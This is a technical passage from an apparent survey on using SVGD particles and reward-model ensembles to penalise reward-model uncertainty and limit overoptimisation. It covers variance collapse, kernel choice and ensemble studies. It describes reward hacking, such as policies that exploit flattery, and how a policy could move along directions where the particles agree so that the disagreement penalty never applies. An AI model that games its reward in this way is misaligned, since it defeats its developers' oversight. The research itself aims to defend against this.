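Particles with fewer trained parameters also have less room to disagree. If the frozen features don't represent flattery, no scoring layer can give it a weight. Adapters can change the features, but they still inherit most of the backbone's behaviour. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak relationship between disagreement among language reward models and their errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models being similar, since all of them came from one pretrained model. Adapters still look like the best starting point, because whole networks need so much compute and scoring layers all rely on the same frozen features.

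### Should the kernel compare weights or rewards?

The kernel determines which differences the repulsion creates. The simplest kernel compares parameters, but models with different parameters can give the same rewards, so pushing their parameters apart may produce no useful disagreement.

LoRA adapters have a redundancy of this kind. An adapter adds the product $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, so doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Doan and colleagues therefore compute the kernel on the products. They rearrange the calculation to avoid forming the full matrices, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 128 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16. This removes one redundancy, but different products can still give the same rewards.

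The quality and flattery example shows how much the kernel matters. Add a third weight, for a feature that is zero in every response. This weight never affects a reward, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The posterior precisions $\Lambda_i$, or inverse variances, are then 198 for quality, 1.24 for flattery and 1 for the unused weight. Suppose the kernel is

$$k(\theta,\theta') = \exp\Big(-\frac1h\sum_i M_i(\theta_i-\theta_i')^2\Big)$$

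where $M_i$ is the importance it gives to differences in weight $i$. Put two particles at equal distances $x$ and $-x$ from the posterior mean, and let $\kappa$ be the kernel between them. The same calculation as for two particles on a line gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{x_i}{2}\Big[-\Lambda_i(1-\kappa)+\frac{4M_i}{h}\kappa\Big]$$

For the particles to stay apart in direction $i$, the bracket must be zero. Both particles share a single $\kappa$, so the bracket can't be zero in two directions at once unless the two directions have the same ratio $M_i/\Lambda_i$. The particles end up separated only in the direction with the largest ratio.

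| What the kernel compares | $M_i/\Lambda_i$, quality | $M_i/\Lambda_i$, flattery | $M_i/\Lambda_i$, unused weight | The particles disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.005 | 0.81 | 1 | the unused weight |
| Rewards on the training pairs | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 | quality |
| Rewards on pairs that also differ by a unit of flattery | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0 | flattery |

With either of the first two kernels, both particles get the same weight on flattery. The disagreement penalty is then zero for flattery, so the policy can flatter without limit. A kernel on weights doesn't distinguish a parameter that has no effect from one that the data failed to determine. A kernel on the training pairs ignores the useless parameter, but it is also barely sensitive to the weight on flattery, because the responses in those pairs hardly differ in flattery. Mixing in 1% of pairs that differ by one unit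 of flattery would be enough to make the particles separate along flattery instead of quality.

Two particles are an extreme case because they can differ in only one direction. Three or more could spread in several, but n particles can differ in at most n − 1 of the millions of directions a reward model has, so the kernel should still have a large influence on which directions they spread in.

For reward models, a kernel on outputs could use the centred rewards on a set $Z$ of prompts and responses:

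$$k(\theta_j,\theta_l) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{h|Z|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Z}\big[\tilde r_j(x,y)-\tilde r_l(x,y)\big]^2\Big)$$

Without centring, the particles could move apart just by changing their offsets. The responses in $Z$ need no labels, so they are easy to collect. Good candidates are responses from the current policy and from an earlier policy deliberately overoptimised against a single reward model. Each particle must also score $Z$ and compute gradients through those scores, which roughly doubles the computation per training step if $Z$ is as large as the minibatch.

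With an output kernel, the gradients that particles share in the attraction term can be misleading. Two networks might compute similar functions with their hidden units in a different order, in which case one network's gradient for its fifth unit doesn't indicate how the other should change its fifth unit. A hybrid update avoids this by using a kernel on weights for attraction and one on outputs for repulsion. But this update no longer follows from minimising the KL divergence, so the convergence results in the last section don't apply. Adapters on a shared backbone probably have less of this problem, since the backbone's units keep their order.

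### Tests on neural networks

D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021), in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, compared these kernels on networks that are small by current standards. In the simplest test, they fitted 50 particles to a curve with data in two separate intervals. A good posterior should be uncertain in the gap between them. The versions of SVGD with output kernels captured that uncertainty and came close to the posterior from HMC, while a deep ensemble and SVGD with a weight kernel failed to capture it.

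They then trained image classifiers on FashionMNIST (50 particles) and CIFAR-10 (20 particles) and tested whether the particles were more uncertain about images from a different dataset. In the table, "detection" is the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. "Disagreement" is the average disagreement on unfamiliar images divided by that on familiar ones.

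| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | Detection | Disagreement | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detection | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 88.9% | 0.938 | 7.57 | 85.4% | 0.854 | 1.53 |
| SVGD, weight kernel | 88.3% | 0.941 | 7.42 | 85.3% | 0.838 | 1.48 |
| SVGD, output kernel (probabilities) | 88.5% | 0.958 | 7.78 | 85.4% | 0.843 | 1.41 |
| Hybrid, repulsion on raw scores | 89.1% | 0.959 | 7.84 | 85.2% | 0.853 | 1.48 |
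| Hybrid, repulsion on probabilities | 88.9% | 0.931 | 7.58 | 85.3% | 0.861 | 1.54 |
| Whole update in output space | 87.8% | 0.974 | 7.77 | 81.9% | 0.782 | 1.47 |

With a weight kernel, SVGD produced slightly less relative disagreement on unfamiliar images than a deep ensemble. Output kernels helped on FashionMNIST. On the larger CIFAR-10 networks, most of the benefit disappeared, and the best hybrid barely beat the ensemble. Adding random noise to that hybrid's updates raised detection to 0.890 and the disagreement ratio to 1.60, but it also raised calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.07 to 0.22.

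These experiments computed the output kernel on batches drawn from the training distribution, like the second kernel in the flattery example, so they do not show whether a kernel computed on unfamiliar inputs would have done better.

A later paper, *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025), also found small differences between SVGD and a deep ensemble. It trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and 20 on FashionMNIST. SVGD's disagreement ratio was 1.95 on CIFAR-10, against 1.88 for the ensemble, and 6.2 on FashionMNIST, against 6.0. All the differences were well within the margin of error.

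In the closest test on a language model, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) trained four rank-16 adapters on Llama2-7B to answer multiple-choice questions (*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold*). They ran ordinary SVGD on LoRA adapters and their own version, which writes each adapter as a product of three matrices and, after every step, adjusts the outer two to keep their columns perpendicular and of length one. The table averages their results over six question sets.

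| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 78.9% | 18.1 points |
| Ensemble of four LoRA adapters | 80.1% | 16.0 points |
| SVGD over four LoRA adapters | 80.1% | 13.0 points |
| Ensemble of four constrained adapters | 80.3% | 15.7 points |
| SVGD over four constrained adapters | 80.6% | 11.3 points |

Repulsion reduced overconfidence more than an ensemble of the same size did, with similar accuracy. This is encouraging because the set-up resembles steps 1 to 6 with adapters as particles. But good calibration on familiar kinds of question doesn't show that the particles would disagree about strange responses, and Tran and colleagues report that accuracy and calibration clearly deteriorated for all methods on chemistry and physics questions unlike the training data. Their target, $e^{-\beta \cdot \text{loss}}$, also uses the average training loss, so it matches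 a posterior with a flat prior only if $\beta$ equals the number of training examples. Better calibration therefore doesn't mean the particles had the posterior's spread.

### SVGD over policies, plans and dynamics

Reinforcement learning has used SVGD since 2017, but mostly with policies as the particles. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, defined a target distribution over policy parameters $\theta$:

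$$q(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\, e^{J(\theta)/\alpha}$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected return, $q_0$ is a prior, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favours high returns. Each particle follows a kernel-weighted average of the particles' policy gradients, plus a term that pushes the particles apart. On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, using a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the best SVGD policy reached a return of 427, compared with 391 for the best of several independent policies and 233 for one policy trained on all the data. SVGD came within 5% of its best return in 238 episodes, compared with 594 for the independent policies.

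The aim there was exploration. If $J$ came from a learned reward model, the target would give high probability to any policy with a high score, including policies that exploit the model's errors. Repulsion would then help find several different exploits. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) also moves policy parameters towards regions of higher expected score.

*Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* applies this idea to language models. Its particles are the 20 expert blocks in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a network that activates only a few blocks for each token. The target is the solution to KL-regularised policy training, $\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{\hat A/\beta}$ up to a constant, where $\hat A$ is a response's estimated advantage over the average. This target is a distribution over responses, but the particles are parameters, so the paper uses each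 expert's policy gradient in place of the gradient of a log-density. It also limits attraction to experts that are often active together and repulsion to those that rarely are. The method is better described as inspired by SVGD than as a sampler for a known posterior.

The method raised the model's Codeforces programming rating by 179 points with a 16,000-token response limit, but made almost no difference at 8,000. Scores on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, and training took 5% to 8% longer. At the 8,000-token limit, the ordinary policy's mathematics and programming scores declined late in training, while the new method's stayed stable. The paper notes that this would fit reward overoptimisation, but that confirming it would require measurements the paper doesn't report, such as the reward model's scores over time.

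In robotics, the particles are often candidate plans. *Stein Variational Model Predictive Control* (2020), an early example, targets a distribution over control parameters conditioned on a good outcome. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) moves action sequences towards a target that multiplies a learned prior by a likelihood based on estimated future reward. *STL-SVPIO* (2026) uses the target $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$ over control inputs within their permitted range. All three methods assign high probability to plans that look good and treat the reward or cost function as given.

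Two other uses do fit a posterior to data. *Dual Online Stein Variational Inference for Control and Dynamics* (2021) infers physical parameters from a robot's observed movements while also inferring its controls. Kaur uses SVGD to train five neural networks to predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, and a planner uses their predictions to choose actions. This resembles the reward-model proposal because a planner can exploit errors in a learned model of the environment, just as a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward.

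Kaur's results were mixed. SVGD beat a deep ensemble at pushing an object (average reward −53 against −69), did about as well at balancing a pole, and seemed to do worse at making a simulated cheetah run (3,600 against 5,394, with a margin of error of 1,441 on the ensemble's figure). Each figure comes from only two or three runs. The planner averages over the networks without penalising their disagreement, so the experiment doesn't test a conservative objective.

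### Particles that look for the policy's weak points

The closest precedent for conservative optimisation comes from robots that push and slide objects of unknown mass and friction. Sathyanarayan, Vantilborgh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Control via Stein Variational Inference for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, use particles that are settings of these physical parameters. If $L(\tau,\theta)$ is the cost of plan $\tau$ when the parameters are $\theta$, the target for the current plan $\tau^*$ is

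$$p'(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{L(\tau^*,\theta)-L(\tau^*,\bar\theta)}$$

where $p$ is the prior and $\bar\theta$ the particles' mean. The particles therefore move towards physical parameters that would make the current plan go badly. The robot replans to reduce its cost across the particles, carries out part of the plan, and updates the particles again.

This is the imaginary adversary's distribution from the section on conservative rewards, $Q^* \propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The two formulas are the same up to a constant when cost is negative reward and $\beta = 1$. The particles here represent the adversary's pessimistic distribution instead of the original beliefs. Averaging the gradient over them is enough to make the plan cautious, because the gradient of the entropic objective equals the average gradient under $Q^*$.

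In 32 simulated trials of each task, the method moved a T-shaped block to within 1 cm of its goal 84% of the time, and an object on a tray 100% of the time. The 2021 method that fits physical parameters to observed movements succeeded 59% and 47% of the time, and a conventional worst-case controller 0% and 28%.

Repulsion may not explain the success on the tray task. Sathyanarayan and colleagues repeated the task with a constant kernel, which has no repulsion and moves all the particles by the same amount. This version also succeeded every time, taking 16.5 seconds on average compared with 12.9 for the Gaussian kernel. A kernel that falls off more slowly with distance took 8.8 seconds.

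The same approach could work for reward models. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the policy's average reward minus the reference model's, according to reward model $\theta$. The target would be

$$p_\pi(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D)\, e^{-J_\theta(\pi)/\beta}$$

and the policy would train on the particles' mean reward. In the flattery example, a policy that adds $f$ units of flattery shifts the mean weight on flattery from 0.3 to $0.3 - 0.81f/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ this reaches zero at 0.37 units, the same amount as under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$.

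This version uses only the particles' mean, so it would depend less on their spread. In the two-particle example, SVGD got the mean exactly right even when the variance was too small. But for a normal posterior the mean is also the most probable value, so a single particle would give the same answer and SVGD would add nothing. Several particles might help with a deep reward model, whose posterior has many peaks. The robot experiments had only a few physical parameters and a uniform prior, so they give little idea of how this would work with millions of parameters. The particles would also have to keep training alongside the policy, because the target changes whenever the policy does.

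## Do the particles spread as widely as the true posterior?

SVGD particles usually spread less widely than the true posterior. When a model has many more parameters than there are particles, the particles settle much closer together than draws from the posterior would, a problem called variance collapse. This alone can make a conservative objective useless. Even an exact posterior would leave other errors, which a later section covers.

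In the flattery example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the recommended amount of flattery is $0.3/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weight on flattery. The true $\sigma$ is 0.9, which gives 0.37 units. If the particles have a standard deviation of 0.1, the recommended amount is 30 units. A response with that much flattery has a penalised reward of 4.5 under the particles' variance, but −356 under the correct variance. There is a 37% chance that the true weight is negative, in which case the flattery makes the response worse.

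The KL penalty would limit the damage, but a variance penalty based on the particles' variance would contribute almost nothing. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average flattery is 0.33 units with the correct variance, 2.7 with the particles' variance and 3 with no variance penalty.

### Why the repulsion gets too weak

Take a standard normal posterior with $d$ parameters. Independent draws from it lie about $\sqrt d$ from the centre and about $\sqrt{2d}$ from each other. Suppose $n$ particles start out spread like this. The median rule sets the bandwidth to $h = 2d/\ln n$, so the kernel between any two particles is about $1/n$. Each particle's own gradient pulls it towards the centre with a weight of 1, because the kernel between a particle and itself is always 1. The other particles together push it outwards by about

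$$\sum_{j}\frac2h(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,\frac1n \approx \frac{\ln n}{d}\,\theta_i$$

With ten particles and 100 parameters, this push is 2.3% of the pull, and with a million parameters it is about 0.0002%. The particles therefore move inwards. As they get closer, the bandwidth shrinks, which strengthens the push until it balances the pull.

We can work out the balance exactly if all the particles are equally far from each other, which is possible when $n \le d+1$. Let $R$ be their distance from the centre and $\kappa$ the kernel between any two of them. Then

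$$\phi(\theta_i) = \frac{\theta_i}{n}\Big[-1+\kappa+\frac{2n\kappa}{h}\Big]$$

Under the median rule $\kappa = 1/n$, and setting the bracket to zero gives $h = 2n/(n-1)$ and

$$R^2 = \ln n$$

For two particles on a line this is 0.69, as in the earlier example. But the formula doesn't contain $d$, and the particles' variance summed over all the parameters is $\ln n$ when it should be $d$. Ten particles have a total variance of 2.3 whether the model has ten parameters or ten million. In the flattery example, a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.9 makes the variance 81 times too small. With ten particles, the average variance per parameter is too small by that factor when the model has only about 190 parameters.

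In *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (2022), Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues traced the problem to the attraction term. They give the details in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms* (2019), which compares SVGD with the MMD descent algorithm. MMD descent uses the same repulsion but averages the attraction over the posterior instead of over the particles. It gets the variance right, but it isn't a practical alternative because it needs samples from the posterior.

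The attraction term is hard to estimate from a few particles. For a normal target and a kernel that widens with the dimension $d$, the mean squared error of a one-sample estimate scales as $d$ for the attraction and as $1/d$ for the repulsion. In SVGD this noise causes a lasting bias, where in other algorithms it often just slows progress, because SVGD can't draw fresh particles and so the same errors recur at every step.

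Ba and colleagues checked this by removing each cause separately. Using many more particles to estimate the attraction gave the right variance, and so did drawing fresh particles at every step. The first fix needs a number of particles that grows with $d$, and the second needs computation that grows with the square of the number of iterations. In later tests, *ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2025) also found that drawing fresh particles biased the mean in high dimensions.

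Ba and colleagues also derived the resting variance when $n$ and $d$ grow together and there are fewer particles than parameters. For a standard normal target, the average variance per parameter approaches

$$\frac{1}{e-1}\cdot\frac nd \approx 0.58\,\frac nd$$

The derivation assumes that the particles, once they stop moving, are nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally far from the centre. The paper's simulations agreed with the formula. The equal-distance calculation gives the same result if the bandwidth is the squared median distance, without dividing by $\ln n$. Under the formula, 20 particles for a scoring layer with 4,096 weights would have 0.3% of the true variance, and 4,096 particles would have only 58%.

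Other experiments found the same problem in much smaller models. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) reports that SVGD with a Gaussian kernel gave a variance of 0.35 for a 20-dimensional normal distribution whose true variance is 1. In *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024), SVGD severely underestimated the spread of a mixture of normal distributions, even with 200 particles in 50 dimensions.

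### How many directions can the particles cover?

The particles' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so $n$ particles can differ in at most $n-1$ directions. Their covariance matrix $\hat C$ therefore has a rank of at most $n-1$. If the reward is linear in the parameters and a response's features differ from the reference's by $v$, the variance of its centred reward is

$$v^\top \hat C\, v$$

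This is zero whenever $v$ is perpendicular to all the deviations. With 20 particles and 4,096 weights, at least 4,077 independent directions have no penalty.

A policy would lose little by moving only in directions in which the particles agree. If it can change the features in any direction, and the direction that raises the mean reward fastest is unrelated to the particles' deviations, then leaving out the 19 directions in which the particles disagree keeps $\sqrt{1-19/4096}$, or 99.8%, of the gain in mean reward per unit of movement. Real responses can't have every combination of features, so avoiding the penalty would be harder in practice.

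Independent draws from the posterior have the same limit on their rank. Their variance is still right on average for any response chosen in advance, because the draws lie far enough from the centre that the large variance in a few directions offsets the zero variance in the rest. They become misleading when the policy optimises against them and moves in the directions where they have no variance. SVGD particles have the same limitation and also lie closer to the centre, so they underestimate the variance even for most responses chosen in advance.

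A wider kernel fixes only part of this. The table shows the equal-distance calculation for ten particles and a standard normal posterior with 4,096 parameters, whose variance is 1 in every direction.

| Bandwidth | Variance in each of the nine directions covered | Variance in the other 4,087 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule, $\mathrm{med}^2/\ln n$ | 0.26 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| $\mathrm{med}^2$ | 0.58 | 0 | 0.0013 |
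| $2d$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0022 |

With a bandwidth of $2d$, the variance is almost exactly right in nine directions, and the remaining error comes entirely from the rank. The particles also take much longer to reach their final spread, because they approach it at a rate of about $2/d$, so training time would have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Does the argument hold for deep networks?

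For any fixed set of responses, the $n$ particles' lists of centred rewards also differ in at most $n-1$ directions, however complicated the networks are. If the penalty is on the variance of the policy's average reward, it does not penalise any change in the response probabilities that is perpendicular to those directions.

The argument is weaker if each response has its own penalty, because two deep networks can disagree about every response, and then every response is penalised. But if the particles are close together, each response's reward is nearly linear in the parameters over the range the particles cover. A response then gets almost no penalty if the gradient of its reward is perpendicular to the differences between the particles.

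LoRA adapters on one backbone may well stay close together. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that adapters may not capture the full diversity of a posterior with many peaks. They note a conjecture that many of these peaks come from reordering a network's units, in which case missing them wouldn't matter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement among language models trained to predict text, with no repulsion between the models. Models that branched off later from a shared training run disagreed much less, and the paper identifies this as a limitation of LoRA ensembles. Disagreement also fell by 24% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size. Part of that decline could be a real reduction in uncertainty, because larger models predict text better.

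A missing direction does no harm if it doesn't affect the reward of any response the policy could produce, and little harm if the data have already determined the reward in that direction. In the example, the standard deviation for quality is 0.07, and reporting zero would only remove a limit of about 200 units.

The directions that the data leave undetermined are the dangerous ones, but they may not need particles. *Projected Stein Variational Newton* (2019) notes that in many problems the posterior differs from the prior in only a few directions, and its method runs the particles only in those. In the other directions the posterior is the prior, so for a linear reward a developer could calculate the missing variance and add it to the penalty. If we treat the flattery weight as undetermined, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so flattery does not increase the penalised reward.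 In a deep network, these directions vary across parameter space, so they would be harder to find.

### Repulsive deep ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, object to the way SVGD averages the gradients of different networks according to how similar their weights are. They argue that this is risky when there are many parameters, and that it can be misleading when the posterior has several peaks. In their method, each network follows only its own gradient, as in a deep ensemble, plus a repulsion term:

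$$\phi(\theta_i) = \nabla\log p_D(\theta_i) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}$$

The fraction estimates $\nabla\log q$, so this approximates the unrestricted steepest direction for reducing the KL divergence. Unlike an ordinary deep ensemble, the method still targets the posterior, but this guarantee, like SVGD's, holds only as the number of networks goes to infinity.

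With few networks, the new update doesn't prevent variance collapse. In the equal-distance calculation with the median rule, its total variance is $(n-1)\ln n/(2n-1)$, about half of SVGD's. For ten particles, it is 1.1, compared with 2.3 for SVGD.

The image experiments are more favourable, especially when the repulsion acts on the networks' outputs. The table uses the detection score and disagreement ratio from the previous section, but detection now relies on the networks' disagreement instead of the entropy of their averaged prediction. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet32 with roughly half a million parameters.

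| Method | FashionMNIST detection | Ratio | CIFAR-10 detection | Ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.975 | 6.39 | 0.736 | 1.67 | 85.6% |
| SVGD | 0.973 | 6.40 | 0.710 | 1.57 | 85.1% |
| Repulsion between weights | 0.970 | 6.38 | 0.735 | 1.66 | 85.9% |
| Repulsion between outputs | 0.980 | 6.89 | 0.758 | 1.75 | 84.9% |

Repulsion between weights gave almost the same results as a deep ensemble. Repulsion between outputs increased disagreement on unfamiliar images, which a conservative reward depends on, but slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. When D'Angelo and Fortuin detected unfamiliar images using the entropy of the averaged prediction instead of disagreement, the deep ensemble did best on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.843 compared with 0.791 for repulsion between outputs.

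### Stronger repulsion

A simpler repair is to multiply the repulsion by a constant $c$. MacDonald, Sisson and Pathiraja (2025), in *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD*, show that this changes the target. With infinitely many particles, the posterior $p_D$ is no longer a resting point. The new one is

$$q(\theta) \propto p_D(\theta)^{1/c}$$

For a normal posterior, this multiplies every variance by $c$. Exaggerating the spread is meant to roughly cancel the collapse when there are few particles. MacDonald and colleagues chose $c=\sqrt d$ because it worked well in experiments.

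In the equal-distance calculation, the total variance becomes $c\ln n$. For ten particles and 4,096 parameters, setting $c=\sqrt d=64$ raises the average variance from 0.06% of the correct value to 3.6%. Correcting the average would require $c$ to be about 1,800. The particles would then have a variance of 455 instead of 1 in each of the nine directions they cover, and still have none in the others.

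MacDonald and colleagues tested the method on the same ten regression datasets and small networks as the original SVGD paper. The average variance of the weights increased on eight datasets and fell slightly on two. The largest increase was from 0.060 to 0.194, on a dataset for which the repulsion was about 20 times stronger. They could also compare the particles with 10,000 samples from a self-tuning version of HMC on eight datasets, and the stronger repulsion brought the particles closer to those samples on seven. It improved the average log-probability of the test data on all ten datasets and took no extra time.

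"Hybrid kernel" also refers to the method from the last section, which uses one kernel on weights for attraction and another on outputs for repulsion. MacDonald and colleagues prove that, for models with one parameter and under some further conditions, the posterior is never a stationary distribution of such updates. A developer who uses a hybrid kernel can still test whether the particles' disagreement is useful, but can't expect adding particles to make it match the posterior's.

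### Particles with a width of their own

Stein mixture inference changes what a particle represents. In the method of Rønning and colleagues, a particle is a whole distribution over parameter settings, usually a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_k$ and its own variance for each parameter. The approximation to the posterior is the average of these distributions:

$$q(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal N(\theta;\,\mu_k, S_k)$$

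For a linear reward, the variance along $v$ is then $v^\top(\hat C+\bar S)\,v$, where $\hat C$ is the covariance of the means and $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_k$. Since $\bar S$ is positive in every direction, the penalty applies in every direction. Of the repairs tested on neural networks here, only this one removes the rank limit.

The method maximises a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, so it still approximates the posterior, but at best only as closely as the chosen mixture allows. In tests with up to 100 dimensions, one particle with a normal distribution recovered the variance of a standard normal target almost exactly. Twenty particles overestimated it, and weakening the repulsion reduced the error. SVGD with 20 particles collapsed, and so did a version that gradually strengthens the attraction during training.

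The most relevant experiment fits a curve to two clusters of data with a gap between them. Rønning and colleagues compared five mixture particles against increasing numbers of SVGD particles, measuring how much probability each method gave to new data. For a network with 46 parameters, SVGD needed eight particles to match the mixture in the gap. For a network with 10,401 parameters, 256 particles were not enough, and the GPU ran out of memory before SVGD caught up. Inside the clusters, a single SVGD particle was enough for both networks, so testing only there would have missed the problem.

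On nine standard regression datasets, mixture particles gave the test data at least as much probability as SVGD did. On handwritten digits, with networks of about 90,000 parameters, mixture particles were more accurate than SVGD (95.7% compared with 94.9%) but less well calibrated (calibration error of 14.8% compared with 13.9%).

Using this method for reward models would take more memory and compute than SVGD. Each particle has about twice as many trainable parameters, and the attraction term needs repeated draws from every particle's distribution. Rønning and colleagues used 55 draws per step for the digits and 100 for the curve. For LoRA adapters, every draw would need a forward and backward pass through the backbone. Scoring layers avoid these repeated passes because the backbone's features can be stored.

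### Using curvature

*Stein Variational Newton Neural Network Ensembles* (Flöge, Moeed and Fortuin, 2024) uses the curvature of the log-posterior to choose better steps. Ordinary Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so it takes longer steps in directions of low curvature and shorter ones in directions of high curvature. The Stein version solves a similar system of equations for all the particles together.

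The Newton step alone doesn't change where the particles can stop, because the solution of its equations is zero wherever the SVGD update is zero. It can therefore speed up particles that are slow to spread out, but it can't correct a spread that is wrong once they stop.

Their kernel can change how widely the particles spread, because it also uses the curvature to measure the distance between them. In the last section, particles separated only in the direction with the highest ratio $M_i/\Lambda_i$ of kernel importance to posterior precision. Measuring distance by curvature makes this ratio the same in every direction. For a normal posterior, the particles then spread as in the last row of the bandwidth table, with nearly the right variance in $n-1$ directions and none in the rest. The method still targets the posterior as the number of particles grows.

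The exact curvature matrix would be too large for most networks, so Flöge and colleagues use approximations, such as keeping only its diagonal. They also tried applying the Newton step to the last layer and ordinary SVGD to the others. With a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, this gave a test loss of 0.241, compared with 0.253 for SVGD and 0.259 for a deep ensemble. Newton steps for the whole network gave 0.261. On predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, the full method had a test loss of 107, compared with 227 for SVGD, although its average predictions were slightly less accurate. These losses don't show whether the particles spread as widely as the posterior, and how well the method would work on large language models remains an open question.

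### Can a larger penalty make up for a narrow spread?

Raising $\lambda$ can correct for this if every variance is too small by the same factor. In the flattery example, the particles' variance is 81 times too small, so raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 40.5 reduces the recommended flattery from 30 units to the correct 0.37. But if the particles' variance for quality is right, the same change reduces the recommended quality from about 200 units to 2.4. Multiplying the repulsion by a constant has a similar limitation for a normal posterior. If all the particles give flattery the same weight, no value of $\lambda$ will help.

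In a real reward model, the errors are likely to differ between directions. Particles may have a reasonable variance in the few directions they cover, which depend partly on the kernel, and almost none elsewhere. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ with human judgements or a gold reward model gets a value suited to the responses the policy produced during tuning. Longer training may move the policy in a direction where the particles differ much less, and the same $\lambda$ would then be too small. Retraining the particles from new starting points could also change which directions they cover.

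One way to check is to collect judgements on several kinds of unusual response, such as very long or very flattering ones, and compare the reward errors with the particles' standard deviation for each kind. If the errors are twice the standard deviation for every kind, multiplying $\lambda$ by four is a reasonable correction. If they are twice the standard deviation for long responses but nine times the standard deviation for flattering ones, the particles need to change.

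## What have experiments with reward-model ensembles shown?

The closest evidence for SVGD comes from deep ensembles of reward models, which lack SVGD's repulsion between members. In most tests, using several reward models works better than using one. It's less clear whether ensembles stop overoptimisation or only delay it, and whether penalising disagreement between the models works better than averaging their rewards.

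The three most informative studies date from 2023 and early 2024. Their models are small and old by late-2026 standards, with policies of at most 7 billion parameters.

### Five members that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers also made a noisy copy of the dataset by flipping a quarter of the labels, since human annotators disagree about that often.

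The five reward models in each ensemble used the same data and settings and differed only in random seed, which changed just the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. Even so, under best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats), ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single reward model did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance never led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

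Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero, so win rates are clearer. Judged by the gold reward, responses chosen with the variance penalty beat those chosen by a single reward model 57% of the time with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the win rate was 74%.

Policy-gradient training was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing gold reward, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it lost much of the possible gain. The variance penalty also outperformed the mean here. With noisy labels and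 the smallest proxies, policies trained with the variance penalty won 59% of comparisons against policies trained on a single reward model, while those trained on the mean won 51%. With the largest proxies, the figures were 63% and 56%.

The change in disagreement during training is the most direct evidence for the mechanism. With clean labels, the variance between the five models almost tripled when the policy was trained on their mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean and by about 20% under the penalty. An unpenalised policy therefore drifts towards responses on which the reward models disagree, and some of this drift can be detected even with models that differ only in their seed.

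The ensemble member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling, while some members with lower losses did, so validation loss is a poor guide to which reward models are safe to optimise. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

### Members from different pretraining runs

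Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied members would help. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" takes its five members from different pretraining runs, while the members of a "finetune ensemble" share one run, as in the previous study. Two of the three tasks, helpful dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, used human preferences. In the third, the policy had to write news summaries consistent with the article.

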